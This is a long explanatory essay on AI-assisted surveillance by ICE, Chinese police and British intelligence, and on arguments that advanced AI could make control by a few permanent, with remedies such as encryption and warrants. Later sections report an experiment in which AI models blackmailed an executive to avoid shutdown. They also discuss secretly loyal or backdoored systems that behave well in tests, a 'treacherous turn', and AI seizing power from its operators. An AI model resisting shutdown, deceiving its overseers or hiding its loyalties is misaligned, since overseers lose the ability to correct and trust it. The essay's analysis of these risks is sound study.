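Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and deports people who are in the United States illegally, and investigates cross-border crimes such as smuggling. It pays the phone company AT&T for "raw data and analytical services", according to an internal document described in *ICE Is Paying AT&T to Dig Through a Mountain of Call Records* (Cox, 2026). Experts and lawmakers call this a mass surveillance programme that may involve trillions of records.

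Call records show who phoned whom and when, but not what they said. Analysts can use them to trace a suspect's contacts, and then the contacts of those contacts. If the suspect has phoned 100 numbers, and each of those has phoned 100 others, the second step reaches up to 10,000 people, nearly all of whom have nothing to do with the suspected offence. Ordinary database software can do this without AI.

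The legal basis for obtaining such records without a warrant goes back to 1979, when the Supreme Court ruled that people cannot expect the numbers they dial to stay private, because they share those numbers with the phone company. Critics reply that the case was about one suspect's telephone, not an archive of calls by much of the population.

Phone location data raises a similar dispute. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. But many apps also collect locations and sell them to advertisers, and data brokers resell them to anyone who pays. Federal agencies argue that the ruling does not cover data on open sale. Critics say that buying the data lets the government avoid the Constitution's warrant requirement. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found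 that three of the department's agencies, including ICE, had bought and used such data without following its privacy policies.

Officers across ICE can use many other tools, according to a document leaked in 2026 and summarised by the Techdirt writer Tim Cushing. These include smartphone location data, facial recognition apps, and software for approaching people online under a false identity. The list does not show how often officers use them or how many arrests follow.

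The clearest claim that AI is used to select people for punishment concerns foreign students. Privacy International notes that in early 2025 the US government reportedly began an "AI-fueled" programme called Catch and Revoke, which reviewed student visa holders' social media accounts to find people it considered supporters of Hamas. The government relied on laws that let the secretary of state cancel visas and seek to deport foreigners whose presence he considers harmful to foreign policy. That March, agents arrested Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student who had co-written an article in her university newspaper criticising the university's response to the war in Gaza. They held her for six weeks before a judge ordered her release.

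It is unclear how much AI contributed to such cases. In a trial that July, an official testified that his analysts had reviewed about 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a website that publishes profiles of critics of Israel. If so, activists had already done much of the searching by hand. In September the judge ruled that the policy of arresting and deporting people for their pro-Palestinian views violated the constitution's protection of free speech, and the government appealed.

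### Joining files and reading number plates

American agencies traditionally kept their records separate, partly so that people would answer one agency honestly without fearing another. In March 2025 President Trump ordered them to share unclassified records more freely. He said the aim was to stop waste and fraud, but immigration enforcement soon benefited too. In April the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to help ICE find people under criminal investigation, which tax law allows in some circumstances. Many immigrants without legal status pay tax, and the government had long encouraged them to do so by keeping their returns confidential.

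ICE then asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied about 47,000, or less than 4%, which shows how hard it can be to join files even when both belong to the same government. One federal judge had found the agreement lawful, but another blocked further sharing in November 2025, concluding that the IRS had probably broken the law by handing over the addresses. Immigrants who heard about the agreement may have stopped filing tax returns anyway, which would leave the government with less money and worse records.

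Data from licence-plate readers can reach federal agencies without any federal database. Flock Safety, a private company, supplies cameras that photograph passing cars, and thousands of local police forces can search one another's images. Police use the images to find stolen cars, missing children and suspects. They do not usually need a warrant, because number plates are publicly visible. Critics argue that enough cameras amount to a tracker on every car, much like the one police used in the 2012 GPS case.

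In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local police had run more than 4,000 searches of Flock's camera network for federal agencies or with a possible link to immigration. Flock said that its customers own the data and decide whom to share it with. But in August, after Illinois officials found that the federal border agency had been able to access data from the state's cameras, the company paused its pilot projects with federal agencies. Illinois law restricts the use of this data for immigration enforcement, but sharing through the network had bypassed that protection. Private firms now supply so much of this equipment that The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026) treats contractors, from Flock to chatbot makers, as a subject in themselves.

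### What British spies admit to

Britain's intelligence agencies have revealed less about their tools than leaks have revealed about ICE's. Privacy International believes that their AI can "likely" analyse sentiment, map relationships, track and predict people's movements, and identify targets, but it has firmer evidence of spending than of use. The Financial Times reported in 2021 that Amazon would host data for the agencies. In July 2025 the government allocated £330 million over four years to a fund that invests in national security technology, some of which may be AI.

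Officials confirm the more routine uses. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said they were using AI for tasks "from summarisation to ideation to helping identify key information in a sea of data". GCHQ, which intercepts communications, said in 2021 that it wanted to use AI to map trafficking networks and find people who abuse children online. Software that can map a trafficking network can also map a protest movement, so agencies could use it for purposes other than the worthy ones they list.

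GCHQ also commissioned a 2020 study from the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, which City A.M. describes in *British spies urged to use artificial intelligence to fight security threats*. The study recommended AI for blocking cyber attacks, analysing video and audio, and automating paperwork, but concluded that AI was unlikely to predict threats from potential terrorists or criminals. The study predates current language models, but terrorists are still rare, so the base-rate problem remains.

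By 2024 the agencies had moved on to the more practical question of how analysts should present intelligence to ministers when AI has helped to produce it. GCHQ and the government's Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned a report on this, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), from CETaS, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. The commission suggests that the agencies expected AI to influence what ministers read, and worried that ministers would trust it too much or too little.

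Privacy International says the agencies use AI "with few guardrails or consequences", but officials can point to the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which requires a minister and then a senior judge to approve a warrant before the agencies hold large sets of personal data. A 2024 amendment loosened this requirement for data that people have little reason to expect to be private. Both sides have a point, since a judge may approve a set of travel records without anyone outside the agency checking what a model infers from it.

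An overseer can examine intelligence agencies' use of AI specifically and still publish something. In *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, Horsley (2026), the official responsible for inspecting New Zealand's two intelligence agencies, reviewed how they use AI or plan to. The public got only an unclassified summary, but an inspector can ask the agencies directly, which Privacy International cannot.

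### Comparing the three countries

| | Chinese police | American immigration agencies | British intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data held | Travel, hotel, phone, internet and camera records, often tied to an identity number | Call and location records, social media, number plates, some tax records | Intercepted communications and large personal datasets, mostly secret |
| Analysis done | Alerts about known people, facial recognition, censorship; prediction of critics still at the research stage | Searching and matching; reported AI review of social media | Summarising and searching; more is likely but unconfirmed |
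| Power to act | Detention, travel restrictions, pressure on relatives and employers | Arrest, detention and deportation, mainly of non-citizens | Agencies pass information to police and ministers, who can act on it |
| Oversight | No independent body that can stop them | Courts, Congress, inspectors general and the press, often after the event | Judges approve warrants; inspectors and a tribunal work largely in private |
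| Evidence of results | Studies of cameras and facial recognition; none of predicting dissidents | Individual cases, but no measure of what AI added | Almost none in public |

The three differ more in what they can do after analysing data than in what they can analyse. American agencies can buy much of the data that Chinese police collect by law, and both can use capable AI models. But American courts can make the government stop, although they are slow. One judge freed Öztürk after six weeks, and another stopped the IRS from giving ICE more addresses after it had already handed over 47,000. The Yangs' victory in court in 2015, by contrast, did not help them.

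In July 2025 Congress gave ICE about $75 billion in extra funding over several years, mostly for detention and for officers and their operations. With more officers and detention places, the agency can act on far more of the addresses it already has, even if its software doesn't improve.

The evidence is weakest on what AI itself contributes. The best-documented cases mostly involve techniques that predate language models, such as checking a ticket against a list of names or following a chain of phone calls. AI may be doing much more in secret, especially in Britain, where too little is public to show either success or abuse. An agency could also easily credit AI with arrests that its officers would have made anyway.

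In the United States, how much power the government gains from surveillance depends on whom it watches. Software can scan a citizen's article about Gaza as easily as a foreign student's, but the government gains much less from scanning the citizen's because it cannot punish a citizen by canceling a visa or deporting her.

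## Could advanced AI make control by a few permanent?

Congress paid for more ICE officers because software can find a person's address, but officers still have to make the arrest. Governments have always needed people for such work, and people sometimes refuse to do it. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei warns that advanced AI could remove this limit, and that autocrats might then repress their citizens in ways that would be "extremely difficult to reform or overthrow".

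He has in mind systems much more capable than today's, which he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His company, Anthropic, supplies AI to American intelligence and defence agencies, so he has a stake in the matter. He thinks democracies should arm themselves with AI, but he lists AI companies, including his own, among the groups that might misuse it.

### The argument

The case for lasting control has five premises:

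1. Rulers depend on many people to watch the population and enforce their orders.
2. Those people can refuse, leak or defect, which limits what a ruler can do.
3. Advanced AI could do both the watching and the enforcing.
4. A ruler who had such AI could find opponents before they organised.
5. The usual causes of a regime's fall would then weaken, so it could last indefinitely.

Amodei makes most of these claims himself. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, focuses on the loss of human checks. It argues that a small group could use AI to seize power, even in a democracy, because the group would no longer need soldiers and officials to cooperate. According to *Isn't the real concern AI-enabled surveillance?*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo has claimed more generally that giving AI the task of keeping control makes power easier to consolidate, and that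 this leads to authoritarianism if taken to its limit.

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asked how a totalitarian regime, one that tries to control nearly every part of life, might last. He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and survive for at least a thousand more. When he repeated the figure on the economics site Econlib (2008), he acknowledged that it involved guesswork.

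### People who can refuse

Suppose a plot fails if anyone helping to prepare it leaks the plan, and each helper has a 1% chance of doing so. With ten helpers, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. With 100 helpers it is 37%, and with 1,000 it is 0.004%. If AI let the plotters manage with ten people instead of 1,000, their plan would be far more likely to stay secret.

In reality, people's decisions depend on what others do. A soldier is more likely to fire, or to lower his rifle, if he sees his comrades do the same. So almost every soldier in an army may obey, or the army may collapse within hours.

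The security forces in Leipzig held their fire in October 1989, and the Romanian army changed sides that December. But in Beijing that spring, when Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, the authorities replaced him and later sent him to prison. The army cleared the square anyway, killing at least hundreds of people. Rulers who doubt their own soldiers can also sometimes use forces with no relatives among the protesters. In January 2026, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, Iran's government used foreign Shia militias as well as live ammunition.

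The risk of refusal therefore limits rulers, but not reliably. People carried out the worst repression of the twentieth century without AI. Machines that always obeyed would make the most difference in cases like Leipzig.

### Could AI do the watching and the enforcing?

AI can already do much of the watching, since a language model can read a population's messages for a small fraction of what human readers would cost. Friend, Reid and colleagues (2025) claim in *Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism* that citywide facial recognition, automatic removal of social media posts and "pre-crime" prediction systems already have "no human in the loop".

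That is plausible for deleting a post but not for what happened in Xinjiang, where officers questioned and detained the people the platform flagged. Carrozza and colleagues point out that the Chinese Communist Party also relies on a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations. The people in this network hear things that cameras don't record, and they can visit someone at home.

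A ruler who needed fewer of them would also depend less on officials who hide bad news, the advantage that Roberts described to Truex.

Enforcement is a much bigger gap. Amodei imagines millions or billions of armed drones, enough to defeat any army and follow every citizen. He concedes that the drones in the Russia-Ukraine war are not yet fully autonomous. No government has kept a population under control with weapons that need no human operators. A drone can threaten or kill someone, but it cannot search a flat, staff a prison or drive the Yangs home from Beijing. People also build, repair and charge the drones, and they could refuse too. Amodei would presumably answer that AI will eventually run the factories as well, which assumes further advances in robotics.

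But a ruler might not need to replace his soldiers if he could watch them closely enough. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of research questions posted on the forum LessWrong, mentions surveillance and lie detection among the ways language models could make coercion easier. At the prices used earlier, a model could read everything 100,000 soldiers and officials write in a day for about $1,300. An officer thinking of defecting has to find out whether others feel the same, and the model would look for those cautious conversations. This would require neither drones nor superhuman intelligence, so it seems a nearer danger than a robot army.

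Using AI to watch officers for disloyalty also has weaknesses. Officers can leave their phones behind and talk on a walk. Because traitors are rare, most of the officers a model flags will be loyal. Wrongly suspecting a colonel is riskier for a ruler than wrongly suspecting a shopkeeper, because the colonel commands troops and may decide that he has nothing to lose by joining a coup.

### Finding opponents before they organise

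Amodei thinks powerful AI might produce a complete list of people who disagree with the government, "even if such disagreement isn't explicit in anything they say or do". He expects it to break into almost any computer system, read the world's electronic communications, and detect pockets of disloyalty while they are still small.

Many people who say nothing in public complain to their families, and an AI system with access to their phones could find them. Doing so would depend more on good access to data than on brilliant inference. Greater intelligence would help much less with people who keep their opinions entirely to themselves, and the calibration dilemma that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe would remain.

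Pan and Roberts both told Truex that AI gives neither governments nor citizens a built-in advantage. During the Arab Spring, commentators described social media as a "liberation technology", but governments later used it for repression. Roberts expects something similar with AI, as citizens and governments keep adapting to each other. Pan adds that models now produce enormous amounts of text, so a government that uses AI to sort information will also have more to sort.

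That history is reassuring only if each side can still learn from the other. When a friend is arrested, a dissident learns what the police look for. But if the police quietly block her promotion or cancel her train ticket, she may never find out why. Pan suspects that ways of stopping people from mobilising will become less visible. And people who warn each other by word of mouth may struggle against a system that its operators can update every night.

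Carrozza and colleagues are doubtful for a different reason. Chinese people keep protesting over unpaid wages, land seizures and pollution because censorship does not fix these problems. Readers can even infer from a deleted post that something important has happened. Surveillance may also reduce people's trust in the government, adding to the discontent it is supposed to contain.

This is good evidence that surveillance does not make people obedient, but weaker evidence that the party is in danger, because a ruler can survive many local protests about wages as long as the protesters don't join forces. The party's control can last even if the Yangs don't give up, provided that 300 families like theirs never march together with a million other people.

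Amodei also fears propaganda from a personal AI agent that gets to know someone over years and gradually shapes all their opinions. Pan is less worried, because the experiments that find persuasive effects take place in artificial settings, while in an election many campaigns compete for people's attention. But a dictatorship can ban competing campaigns. Pan does worry that if most people get their information from a few models, whoever controls those models would have a lot of influence.

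### How long is permanent?

Regimes can fall in several ways, so a ruler who guards against only one gains less than he might expect. Suppose a coup, an uprising and a foreign war each have an independent 1% chance of ending a regime in any year.

| Dangers that remain | Yearly chance of falling | Years it has an even chance of lasting | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at 1% each | 3% | 23 | Practically zero |
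| Two, at 1% each | 2% | 34 | Practically zero |
| One, at 1% | 1% | 69 | 0.004% |
| One, at 0.1% | 0.1% | 693 | 37% |

Eliminating uprisings adds only 11 years. To last a thousand years, the regime would have to nearly eliminate every danger at once. The claim that AI could make this possible is much stronger than the claim that AI helps dictators. The table assumes that the dangers stay constant, but a regime that survives its first decades may become more entrenched. Even if the regime lasted only 69 years, most of the people under it would live under it for the rest of their lives.

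Most dictators who are overthrown fall to coups by insiders. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings about a tenth. AI that helps a ruler read his ministers' messages might make coups rarer, but a security minister could also use it to plot one. A participant in the discussion of *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* asks whether the few people who controlled powerful AI would cooperate. They might instead compete to build stronger systems and lose control of those systems. However, a coup may only replace one ruler with another who inherits the cameras and the files, so control by a few could last even if no particular dictator does.

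A ruler's death can change more. Caplan wrote on Econlib (2005) that the best thing about totalitarian regimes was that the main ones did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. North Korea is a counterexample. The Kim family has held power there since 1948 and has twice passed it from father to son.

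In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Clare (2024) suggests that AI could solve the succession problem by preserving a regime's ideology and goals in a system that outlives its founder. But if the founder's heirs can alter the system, they can relax its rules, as Stalin's heirs relaxed his. If they can't, they have to obey a system that applies the founder's instructions to situations he never imagined, and it is doubtful whether any human would still be in charge.

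Economic failure helped bring down the Soviet Union, but a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of North Koreans in the 1990s did not bring down the Kims. AI might make economic failure less dangerous to rulers by making them less dependent on their people. *Extreme power concentration* compares this to oil states, whose governments live on oil revenue and usually have poor political records. If AI did most of the work, every government might be able to live on revenue from its data centres, and strikes by people whose labour was no longer needed would have little effect. This is speculative, since governments still get most of their revenue from taxing what people earn, spend and produce.

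Foreign countries can weaken a regime without attacking it. East Germans watched West German television, and in 1989 they could escape through Hungary. A regime could escape foreign pressure only by dominating the world or insulating itself from it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He also worries that AI could be used to find nuclear submarines or blind the satellites that detect missile launches, though he isn't sure this is feasible. Clare considers global domination by one totalitarian power unlikely. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country now earns more than a quarter of the world's income.

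Several powers could also balance one another while each repressed its own people, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Amodei thinks these regimes would be very hard to overthrow, because their citizens would have no powerful AI of their own. He proposes arming democracies as a remedy, but *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* calls his argument strange, since he concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. Rivalry may also give democracies a reason to build tools that a later government could use against its own citizens, a danger Amodei acknowledges.

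### Who controls the ruler's AI?

Greitens's coercive dilemma would remain even if a ruler replaced his secret police with AI, because the people who build and run the AI might know enough to take his place.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how whoever trains an AI system could make it secretly loyal to someone, so that it behaves normally in every test but serves that person when it matters. A president might buy a system to protect himself from his generals and discover too late that it is loyal to an engineer who trained it. Rulers who buy surveillance equipment abroad already depend on outsiders in a simpler way. Myanmar's generals use a system that Geedge updates from China, and they probably can't check everything an update does.

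The problem may grow as AI becomes more expensive. *All Watched Over* (2026) notes that computers have become smaller and more widely distributed since the 1970s, but the most capable AI systems need ever larger data centres. It asks whether the ruler of Amodei's "country of geniuses" would be the company that owns the data centre or the AI itself. Most governments could not build such a system without a foreign company's model or chips, so someone outside the country could withhold updates or spare parts.

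A ruler could run several AI systems and have each watch the others, much as Saddam Hussein kept rival security agencies. This helps if the systems come from different developers, but copies of the same model may share a flaw or a hidden loyalty. Someone still has to decide which system to believe when they disagree.

A contributor to the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that an attempt by a few people to seize power using AI could make it easier for the AI to seize power for itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI, and couldn't easily have other people supervise it, because those people might stop the coup.

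### When the AI is the better-informed party

An AI system that reads every message in a ministry would know a great deal about the officials, while they would see only the reports it produced. This would give the AI the surveillance advantage. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) expects superintelligent systems to work hundreds of times faster than people and take in far more data. He thinks they could replace the people who meant to use them.

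This would take more than knowledge. A system that only answers questions has what Dahl called a base of power but few means of using it. It gains those means if it can also send messages, move money and assign officers to cases. It would still need an aim that conflicts with what its operators want. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, say a model deceives when its outputs do not match what its internal workings suggest. They also describe a "treacherous turn", in which a system seems to share its developers' aims during training but reveals different ones once it is capable enough to act on them.

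In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave AI models control of email at an imaginary company. From the messages, a model could learn that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Without being told to, several leading models used what they had read to blackmail him in most of the trials, threatening to expose the affair. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of them.

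The experiment shows that models can work out how to use private information as leverage. However, the researchers had deliberately left them few other ways to avoid being shut down, and knew of no case of such leverage in real use. The experiment does not show how often models would use it in an ordinary office, or that they could keep control of anything for long afterwards.

Officials can also check an AI system in ways they could not check a secret policeman. They can copy it, put each copy in a different imaginary situation and compare what the copies do. Researchers can also partly read its internal workings. These checks are less useful if a model can recognise a test and behave well until it is over. They also require skilled staff, whom a ruler may have dismissed because he did not trust them.

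### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a reason why well-meaning people, not just rulers who want power, might build near-total surveillance.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white or grey, meaning beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been one, but they require materials that are very hard to make. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery.

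His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve its most serious collective problems, and some people would cause mass destruction if they could. He defines devastation as a catastrophe at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population.

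Some arithmetic shows why ordinary policing might not be enough. Among eight billion people, suppose one in ten million would use such a weapon. That makes 800 attackers. If the police stop each one with a probability of 99%, the chance that they stop all 800 is

0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03%.

A 90% chance that no attacker succeeds would require missing at most about one in 7,600. Bostrom therefore imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software flags signs of danger for officers to review.

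The reasoning is sound if such a weapon exists, hundreds of people would use it, and nothing else can stop them. Most replies reject the last condition. A critic of the essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that very good vaccines or protective equipment could also make a dangerous biological technology survivable. The critic adds that Bostrom analyses mass surveillance more than he recommends it.

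Governments could also watch materials instead of people. If only 1% of the 800 could get the materials they needed, eight would remain, and police who caught each one with a probability of 98.7% would have a 90% chance of stopping them all. That is still a demanding rate, but it doesn't require everyone to wear a camera. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 firms that sell custom DNA filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. Checking a few dozen firms would be far cheaper than watching eight billion people, but the United States still did not require such checks when he wrote.

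Surveillance of everyone would also have the base-rate problem. Software that wrongly flagged 1% of the world's population would flag 80 million innocent people to find 800 would-be attackers. Looking for equipment and purchases might work better than guessing at intentions. But the surveillance would have to cover every country, since an attacker could move to one without it, so it would probably need some form of world authority. Caplan warns that turning to world government to prevent catastrophes could lead to totalitarianism, which he considers the greater threat.

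Amodei takes both dangers seriously. Futurism's *In Excelsis AI* quotes his warning that an overreaction to AI-driven terrorism could lead to "an autocratic surveillance state". Which danger is greater depends on whether a black ball is coming and whether any government could be trusted with the panopticon, and there is little evidence on either point. It seems reasonable to try vaccines and checks on suppliers before anything as hard to undo as a panopticon.

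### What to watch for

Current evidence supports parts of the argument for lasting control. Rulers depend on people who sometimes refuse, and AI makes analysis much cheaper. In China, facial recognition appears to have reduced local unrest, and police purchases have helped the firms that sell the technology innovate. But no government has used AI to do without enforcers, and nobody has shown that a police force can find future rebels who have left no trace of their views. There is also no regime that clearly would have fallen without AI. The claim that control could last for centuries depends on machines that do not exist yet, so today's failures are only weak evidence against it.

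Carrozza and colleagues think the risk is greatest in countries that are only now becoming authoritarian. China spent decades building its network of committees and informers before it added AI, whereas a government today can buy key components of a surveillance system ready-made. Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia have all shown interest in such tools. Once a country has linked facial recognition to its identity database, the system is hard to remove, whoever wins the next election. People in these countries may also do worse at the game of cat and mouse Roberts describes, because they have had less time to learn it.

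Several developments would change how likely lasting control looks.

| | More likely if | Less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Governments use autonomous weapons against crowds | Officers still have to make the arrests, and some refuse |
| Elites | Coups and leaks become rare where rulers monitor officials with AI | Insiders keep toppling rulers who monitor them closely |
| Opposition | Police arrest organisers before anyone protests, with few mistakes | Large movements keep surprising well-equipped governments |
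| Succession | New leaders cannot alter the systems they inherit | New leaders dismantle the controls, or let them decay |
| Rival powers | One government or company gets far ahead in AI and makes its own chips | Several rivals keep comparable AI and can withhold supplies from one another |

Some of these signs would be hard to interpret. If protests stopped in a country full of cameras, its people might be content or too frightened to protest, or the police might be arresting organisers before anyone heard of them. Coups are rare enough that a decade without one proves little. Changes in enforcement would be easier to see, because a government that no longer needed soldiers to control its own people could have far fewer of them.

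## What can reduce the watcher's advantage?

Governments still need phone companies for data, suppliers for software and officers for arrests. Each dependency gives someone a chance to obstruct the government.

### Making data harder to get

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read it. The company that carries the message has no key, so it cannot hand one over even if a government orders it to. WhatsApp and Signal work this way.

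The government can still break into an encrypted phone, but that costs far more than reading unprotected messages. In 2016 the Israeli firm NSO was charging governments $650,000 to spy on ten iPhones, plus a $500,000 set-up fee, according to documents the New York Times obtained. At $65,000 a phone, breaking into a million phones would cost $65 billion, or $650 million with a 99% discount. If those million people's messages were not encrypted, a language model could read them for about $13,300 a day. Encryption therefore does little to protect a dissident the police already badly want to watch, but it forces the police to choose whom to watch.

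Encrypting messages usually still leaves visible who wrote to whom, and when. A company can protect people by not keeping those records. When an American grand jury demanded a Signal user's data in 2016, Signal could supply only the date the person joined and the date of the last connection, because it had stored nothing else.

A serious drawback of encryption is that companies can't look for images of child abuse in messages they can't read. Reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. A new way of grouping related reports explains much of the fall, but Meta's decision to encrypt Messenger by default probably explains some of the rest. A special key for the police would help only as long as nobody else got hold of it. Chinese hackers who entered American phone companies' networks in 2024 reportedly reached the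 systems used for court-ordered wiretaps.

Deleting data limits what anyone can find later. One person's messages over ten years come to about 18 million words, but if the company storing them deletes them after 30 days, a search finds only 150,000. New Hampshire makes police delete most number-plate scans within three minutes unless they match a vehicle the police are looking for. The cameras can still spot a stolen car, but detectives can't use them to find out who drove past a bank last Tuesday.

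It is unclear how many crimes go unsolved because of such rules. In 2010 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that made phone companies keep six months of call records. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law found no sign that police solved fewer crimes afterward, although a few more unsolved murders would be hard to detect in national statistics.

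Agencies can get around many of these protections by buying data that apps have collected. In April 2024 the US House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a court order for much of this data, but the Senate never voted on it. A newer bill, the Surveillance Accountability Act, would require probable cause before federal law enforcement could access Americans' private digital data. It has been in committee since April 2026, according to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* Montana restricted data purchases by its own agencies in 2025, but the law is too recent to show much about its effects. A ban deprives investigators of quick leads and does not stop a foreign spy agency from buying the same records.

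### Section 702 and data the government already has

Rules on collection don't affect records that a government already holds, so the law has to limit who may search those records and why.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. When one of those foreigners exchanges messages with an American, the American's messages go into the same database. The FBI can search the database for that American by name without asking a judge, so an agent may read messages he could not have got a warrant to collect.

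*The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a pseudonymous newsletter by Locke Step, reports that a 2022 surveillance court opinion counted more than 278,000 improper searches. The subjects included people arrested during the George Floyd protests, suspects in the Capitol attack, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. More than two dozen advocacy groups cited some of these abuses in a November 2026 letter to Congress. According to Common Dreams' *Coalition Says Don't Renew Spying Power in NDAA*, the groups want a warrant requirement for such searches and an end to purchases from data brokers. They argue that these changes are more urgent now that AI makes it cheap to analyse Americans' data.

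A warrant requirement restores some of the work that technology has removed from surveillance. FBI searches for Americans in this data fell from nearly three million in the year to November 2021 to about 5,500 in the year to November 2024, after the bureau changed its software and tightened its rules. If each search had needed a two-hour warrant application, the applications would have taken about 3,000 people working full time in the earlier year and fewer than six in the later one. The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because a single hacking investigation accounted for about 1.9 million of the earlier searches. But the drop suggests that even internal rules can change what agents do.

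Warrants also leave a sworn record that someone can check, while an ordinary database search leaves only a log entry. The FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, contained 17 significant errors and omissions, and judges approved them anyway. Although some people conclude from this that warrants are worthless, Locke Step argues that the case shows their value, because an inspector general could find the errors only by reading what agents had sworn to in writing.

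Officials reply that the messages were lawfully collected and that warrants would slow urgent investigations. They add that many searches are meant to protect people targeted by foreign hackers or spies. A judge could not easily issue a warrant against a victim who has done nothing wrong, though an exception for people who consent to the search would solve part of this problem. In April 2024 a proposal to require warrants failed in the House in a 212–212 tie.

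The law expired in June 2026, but the surveillance continued. Existing court orders allow collection until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). In April, the House had voted to renew the law until 2029, with criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules but no warrant requirement. The Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up that bill. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has testified that the lapse did not substantially reduce collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* He still wants the law renewed in case internet companies stop cooperating.

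Jim Himes, the Democrat who is due to chair the House Intelligence Committee in January, wants to renew Section 702 before his party takes control of Congress. He expects the new Congress to insist on a "very different 702". His Senate counterpart, Mark Warner, says a renewal this year would have to be part of a larger bill. The annual defence bill is the obvious candidate, but Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported in December that it might fail too, because of disagreements over the Iran war and more than $1 trillion in spending.

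A legal limit on how data is used protects people only while the law is in force. American law kept census answers confidential until Congress suspended that protection in 1942. Nobody can misuse records that no longer exist, so there is reason to delete data even when the rules on searching it are good.

### Rules for analysis

The European Union's AI Act bans some kinds of analysis. The bans took effect in February 2025, and companies that break them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

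| Banned use | Main exceptions |
|---|---|
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Finding certain victims and missing people; preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life; finding suspects in listed serious crimes |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality alone | Helping a person assess facts that are directly linked to a crime |
| Building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet or camera footage | None |
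| Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety reasons |
| Using biometric data to infer someone's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data |

Police can use live facial recognition under an exception only if their country has a law allowing it, and a judge or independent authority normally has to approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours.

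The Act has two large gaps. It regulates facial recognition on recorded footage but does not ban it, so police may be able to film a march and identify the marchers later. It also does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A government might claim this exclusion by calling a protest movement a threat to national security, and a court would have trouble checking the claim if the evidence were secret.

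Hungary's parliament passed a law in March 2025 that let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned events. Critics argued that this use would break the EU's AI Act. That June, more than 100,000 people joined the Budapest Pride march despite a police ban, and the police said they would not punish those who took part. It is hard to tell whether the Act influenced that decision, because a crowd that large is difficult to punish anyway.

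The bans also prevent some arrests. London's Metropolitan Police, which the Act does not cover, used live facial recognition to check more than three million faces against its watch list in the year to September 2025. By its own count, this led to 962 arrests and only ten false alerts.

Governments can also restrict exports of surveillance technology. American limits on chips may have slowed Geedge. The United States put Sandvine on a trade blacklist in 2024 and removed it after the company promised to leave dozens of countries, but Geedge had already replaced Sandvine in Pakistan. Export limits therefore work best when few countries make the product. Otherwise, the customer may just buy from a less scrupulous seller.

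### Judges, inspectors and appeals

A court can correct a watcher's mistake, but the person harmed may need years and very determined lawyers. In January 2005 police at San Francisco airport arrested Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, because her name was on the American no-fly list. It was there because an FBI agent had ticked the wrong boxes on a form. The government fought her lawsuit for years, partly by claiming that the evidence was a state secret, and she did not win until 2014.

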